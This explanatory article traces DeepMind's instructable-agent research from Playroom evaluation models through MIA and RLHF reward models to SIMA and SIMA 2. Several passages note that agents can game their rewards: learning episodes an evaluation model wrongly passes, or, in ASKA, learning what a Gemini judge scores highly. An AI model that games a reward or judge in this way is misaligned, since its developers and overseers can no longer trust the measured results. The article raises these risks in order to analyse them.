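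The last complaint is that DeepMind released no environment, data, code or trained agents with the paper. A researcher outside the project regretted this in *TL;DR*, an online summary, but praised the appendix for documenting the design decisions in unusual detail, down to the training settings. The appendix even includes the agents' vocabulary and the table of spelling corrections. A well-funded laboratory could use it to attempt something similar, running thousands of simulated rooms at once and paying its own players. But the appendix does not let anyone rate the original episodes again or test a different agent in the same room.

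## Human feedback as the training signal

The group also used the 2020 ratings to train an evaluation model, a network that predicts whether raters would pass an episode. The group wrote that it might train agents directly on such a model's predictions if the model captured success robustly. This took two more years and required a better imitation agent and a different way of asking people for their judgement.

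### Predicting the raters' verdicts

The model received frames from the solver's view and the instruction, and estimated the probability of success. It learned only from games in which people carried out instructions. Raters had passed the great majority of those, and a model could achieve high accuracy by passing everything, so the group measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the model gets right. Passing everything scores 50 per cent on this measure. The model scored 82 per cent on human episodes but only 62 per cent on the best agent's, while additional human ratings scored about 90 per cent.

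The model was much better at comparing agents. Across agents ranging from nearly random to the best, its predicted success rates closely followed the actual rates (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). Wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out in an average over thousands of episodes. These errors are more dangerous in training, because an agent can learn to produce episodes that the model wrongly passes. An agent in training would also behave more like the agent on which the model scored 62 per cent than like a person.

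### A better imitator

The group's next agent, MIA (multimodal interactive agent), still learned without reward. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* introduced both MIA and the Playhouse, which has several adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. Episodes lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each, some of them free-form. The 310,075 episodes last 2.94 years in total, nearly three times as long as the Playroom data, and contain 778,808 different instructions.

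The group simplified training by dropping the discriminator, the practice games and the simulator's answers about which objects were in view, leaving only cloning and language matching. It also had MIA receive a new image only every eighth step and choose eight movements in a row. This second change helped considerably, though the group could only guess why. More data explained only part of the progress. When trained on the old Playroom recordings, MIA still beat the earlier cloned agent by an average of 20 per cent on the scripted probe tasks, even though that agent had used the simulator's answers.

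In live tests MIA succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, which was 75 per cent of the human rate. The abstract presents that ratio as a success rate, with MIA interacting successfully "75% of the time". The first two figures imply that people succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time, in line with the 2020 ratings. MIA's result isn't directly comparable with the 59 per cent of 2020, because the rooms and tasks had changed and setters now judged their own games.

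MIA also learned new words quickly. It needed less than 12 hours of recorded play to learn to lift a drum and name its colour, and about one hour to learn to "clear" a table or shelf, which it could not do before.

The probe tasks showed that answers to even simple questions are hard to check with a program. A check on an object's colour has to allow for "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue", and correcting the counting check afterwards could change the score it gave by up to 30 per cent. An agent rewarded by such a check would learn to avoid correct answers that the programmer had not thought of.

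### A faster test with human judges

Live testing took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or roughly 180 hours of play. People also tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, which raised their scores. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* proposed a quicker alternative in May 2022, the Standardised Test Suite, which has 160 scenarios from recorded games between people, ten in each of 16 categories. The simulator replays a game up to a chosen moment, taking the agent through the recorded solver's actions, and then lets the agent continue alone. Each agent gets ten tries at every scenario, and raters mark each recorded try as a success or failure. The suite needed less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing did.

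The group compared the suite with live testing by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put agents in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with live testing was 0.81 for the suite, 0.64 for scripted probe tasks, and 0.46 for the probability agents assigned to recorded human actions. The reported significance levels imply a sample of about twenty agents, so the true gap between the suite and the probes could be much smaller or larger. The suite also can't test conversation, since the setter does nothing after the agent takes over.

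People averaged only about 73 per cent on the suite, although experts came close to 100. When the group reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had failed, it attributed 59 of the failures to the players and 41 to the rating. Some raters had made obvious mistakes, some answers were ambiguous, and some raters were very strict, for example rejecting an arrangement because its potted plants lay on their sides. Such errors make a test less reliable, and if the same judgements are used as a reward, the agent learns from the errors too.

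### Comparing moments within one recording

Developers of language models often collect feedback by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Two Playhouse episodes are harder to compare because they differ in their rooms, requests and conversations. An agent might count the chairs correctly in one and almost finish a tower in the other. Even if both episodes start in the same room, long interactions soon diverge.

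For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which does not list Hill as an author, the group asked people to compare different moments of the same episode. The method runs as follows:

1. People give tasks to an agent trained by imitation. In some episodes a second person watches and takes over when the agent fails.
2. Raters go through the recordings and mark moments of progress or regression. If the task is to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck is progress and picking up something else is regression. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, which also included games between people.
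3. A reward model learns to assign a utility U to everything that has happened in an episode so far. U should rise across a mark for progress and fall across a mark for regression.
4. The agent starts from its imitation-trained policy and practises with setter replay. Its reward at each step is the change in U, and it continues to imitate the human recordings at the same time.

Let U₁ be the utility at an earlier moment and U₂ the utility at a later one. The model gives the probability that a person prefers the later moment as

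P = σ(U₂ − U₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is −ln σ(U₂ − U₁) if all the marks between the two moments are positive, and −ln σ(U₁ − U₂) if all are negative. If there are no marks, a penalty on (U₂ − U₁)² keeps the utility roughly level. Training skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

Suppose U is 0.2 just before an agent picks up the right duck and 1.6 just after. The difference is 1.4, so the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the later moment being better. A positive mark between the two moments gives a loss of 0.22, while a negative one would give 1.62 and push the two utilities towards the opposite order. An agent in training receives a reward of 1.4 for the pick-up, and −1.4 if it drops the duck and U falls back to 0.2. Over an episode, the undiscounted rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one.

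The loss in the paper's main text has a different sign convention. For a positive mark it contains ln σ(U₁ − U₂), with the utilities reversed and no minus sign in front. Maximising this expression would train the model to assign higher utility to the earlier moment. Minimising it pushes the utilities in the right direction, but the expression falls without limit as the gap grows. The pseudocode in Appendix A.3 gives the standard form used above. That loss approaches zero as the gap grows in the right direction, and it also fits the paper's description of the marks.

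To make the reward model use the instruction, the group sometimes replaced the instruction or the solver's answer with one from another episode and treated the result as a failure. The group also tried a network that predicted the marks directly, and gave the agent a reward of +1 or −1 for each predicted mark. This approach did better than imitation alone but significantly worse than the utility model.

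### What feedback improved

The agent trained with feedback succeeded in 89 per cent of live interactions. The paper gives this as both 92 and 93 per cent of the human rate, which implies that people succeeded about 96 or 97 per cent of the time. On the probe task of putting one object next to another, imitation training stopped improving the score after about 700,000 updates, and adding feedback roughly doubled it. The agent also outperformed an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters.

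The group gave another agent programmed rewards on the six probe tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios from episodes in which people had tried to give the agent difficult requests. Judged on the probe tasks alone, it would have looked like the better agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the source of the reward, however, because this agent practised six kinds of generated instruction, while the other practised the whole range of human requests. The source of the reward and the range of requests are hard to separate in this environment, since nobody could program a check for every request.

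The group also tested whether it could repeat the process, using requests to build towers. It collected and marked 55,000 episodes with the imitation-trained agent, trained a new agent on the feedback, and then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people on this task. Those people were ordinary players who may have been clumsy with the controls, and the test covered only one kind of request.

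The group acknowledged several limits:

- Feedback improved movement much more than language.
- The reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to what raters have seen, so people have to mark new episodes as the agent changes.
- Raters may judge what is happening at the moment and miss its later consequences. An agent trained on such marks may avoid a step that looks like a setback even when the task requires it.

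The training settings probably made the last problem worse, because they discounted rewards by 4 per cent per step. A reward 50 steps away therefore counted only about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one.

### From the Playhouse to video games

The group suggested starting from large models trained on internet data, which might require less human data. DeepMind took up this idea in SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent), which follows instructions in commercial video games and research environments. Google DeepMind (2024), as the lab was by then called, presented SIMA as a move from mastering individual games to a general agent that takes instructions.

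The technical report *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), which Hill co-authored, lists him and Shane Legg as past project leads, meaning that each was responsible for all aspects of the project for part of its duration. This was a broader role than Hill's on the Playroom. The report credits the original concept to Legg, Frederic Besse and Tim Harley.

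SIMA kept the setter and solver for part of its data collection. It also kept the Playhouse, adding cooking and painting. The agent saw the screen and used a keyboard and mouse, mostly for tasks that take less than about ten seconds. Instead of a vision network trained from scratch, it used two pretrained models, one that matches images with text and one that predicts video. These improved performance overall, though the gain was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments tested.

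Abi Raad and colleagues trained SIMA by behavioural cloning rather than from human feedback, and again used human judgement only for evaluation. One likely reason is cost, since each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor and the team could not run the hundreds or thousands of copies that reinforcement learning often requires. On a set of tasks in the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky*, SIMA succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for experienced players and 11 per cent for an agent that received no instructions. The judges were strict, failing players who completed the task if they did something irrelevant first.

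*SIMA 2* (2025) replaced most of this design with a single pretrained model, a small version of Google's Gemini that writes keyboard and mouse commands as text. The model first learned from recordings of people playing, supplemented by examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. It then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checked whether it had succeeded. Hill is again listed as an author, though the list does not describe individual contributions, and the team dedicated the work to the memory of Hill and Fabio Pardo.

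SIMA 2 again used programmed rewards, but it also did well with human judges. It roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate and came close to experienced players, both on programmed tests and on tasks that people rated. So the 2022 result doesn't mean that agents trained with programmed rewards always fail with people. SIMA 2 practised on a much wider range of tasks, many of them suggested by human players, and started from a model that already understood varied language.

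Pretraining alone was not enough. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2 per cent of the programmed tests and a larger one on 7.0 per cent. This supports the view that acting in a world takes more than knowledge from text and images, although a model may fail such tests because it can't work the controls rather than because it misunderstands the words. Training on gameplay also lowered scores by about 15 per cent on a mathematics test and 20 per cent on a science test, relative to the original model.

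Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded, and described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

For games without programmed checks, the team replaced the setter and the rater with Gemini models. One proposes tasks, and another watches the agent's attempts and scores them from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. People influence the reward only indirectly, through the scoring instructions, which the team adjusted until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

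The team tried this in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds of practice it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. Gemini supplied both the rewards and these scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. A separate test is better evidence that the agent improved at the game itself. After practising on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent took instructions from people and got much further through *ASKA* than before, building a shelter within an hour.
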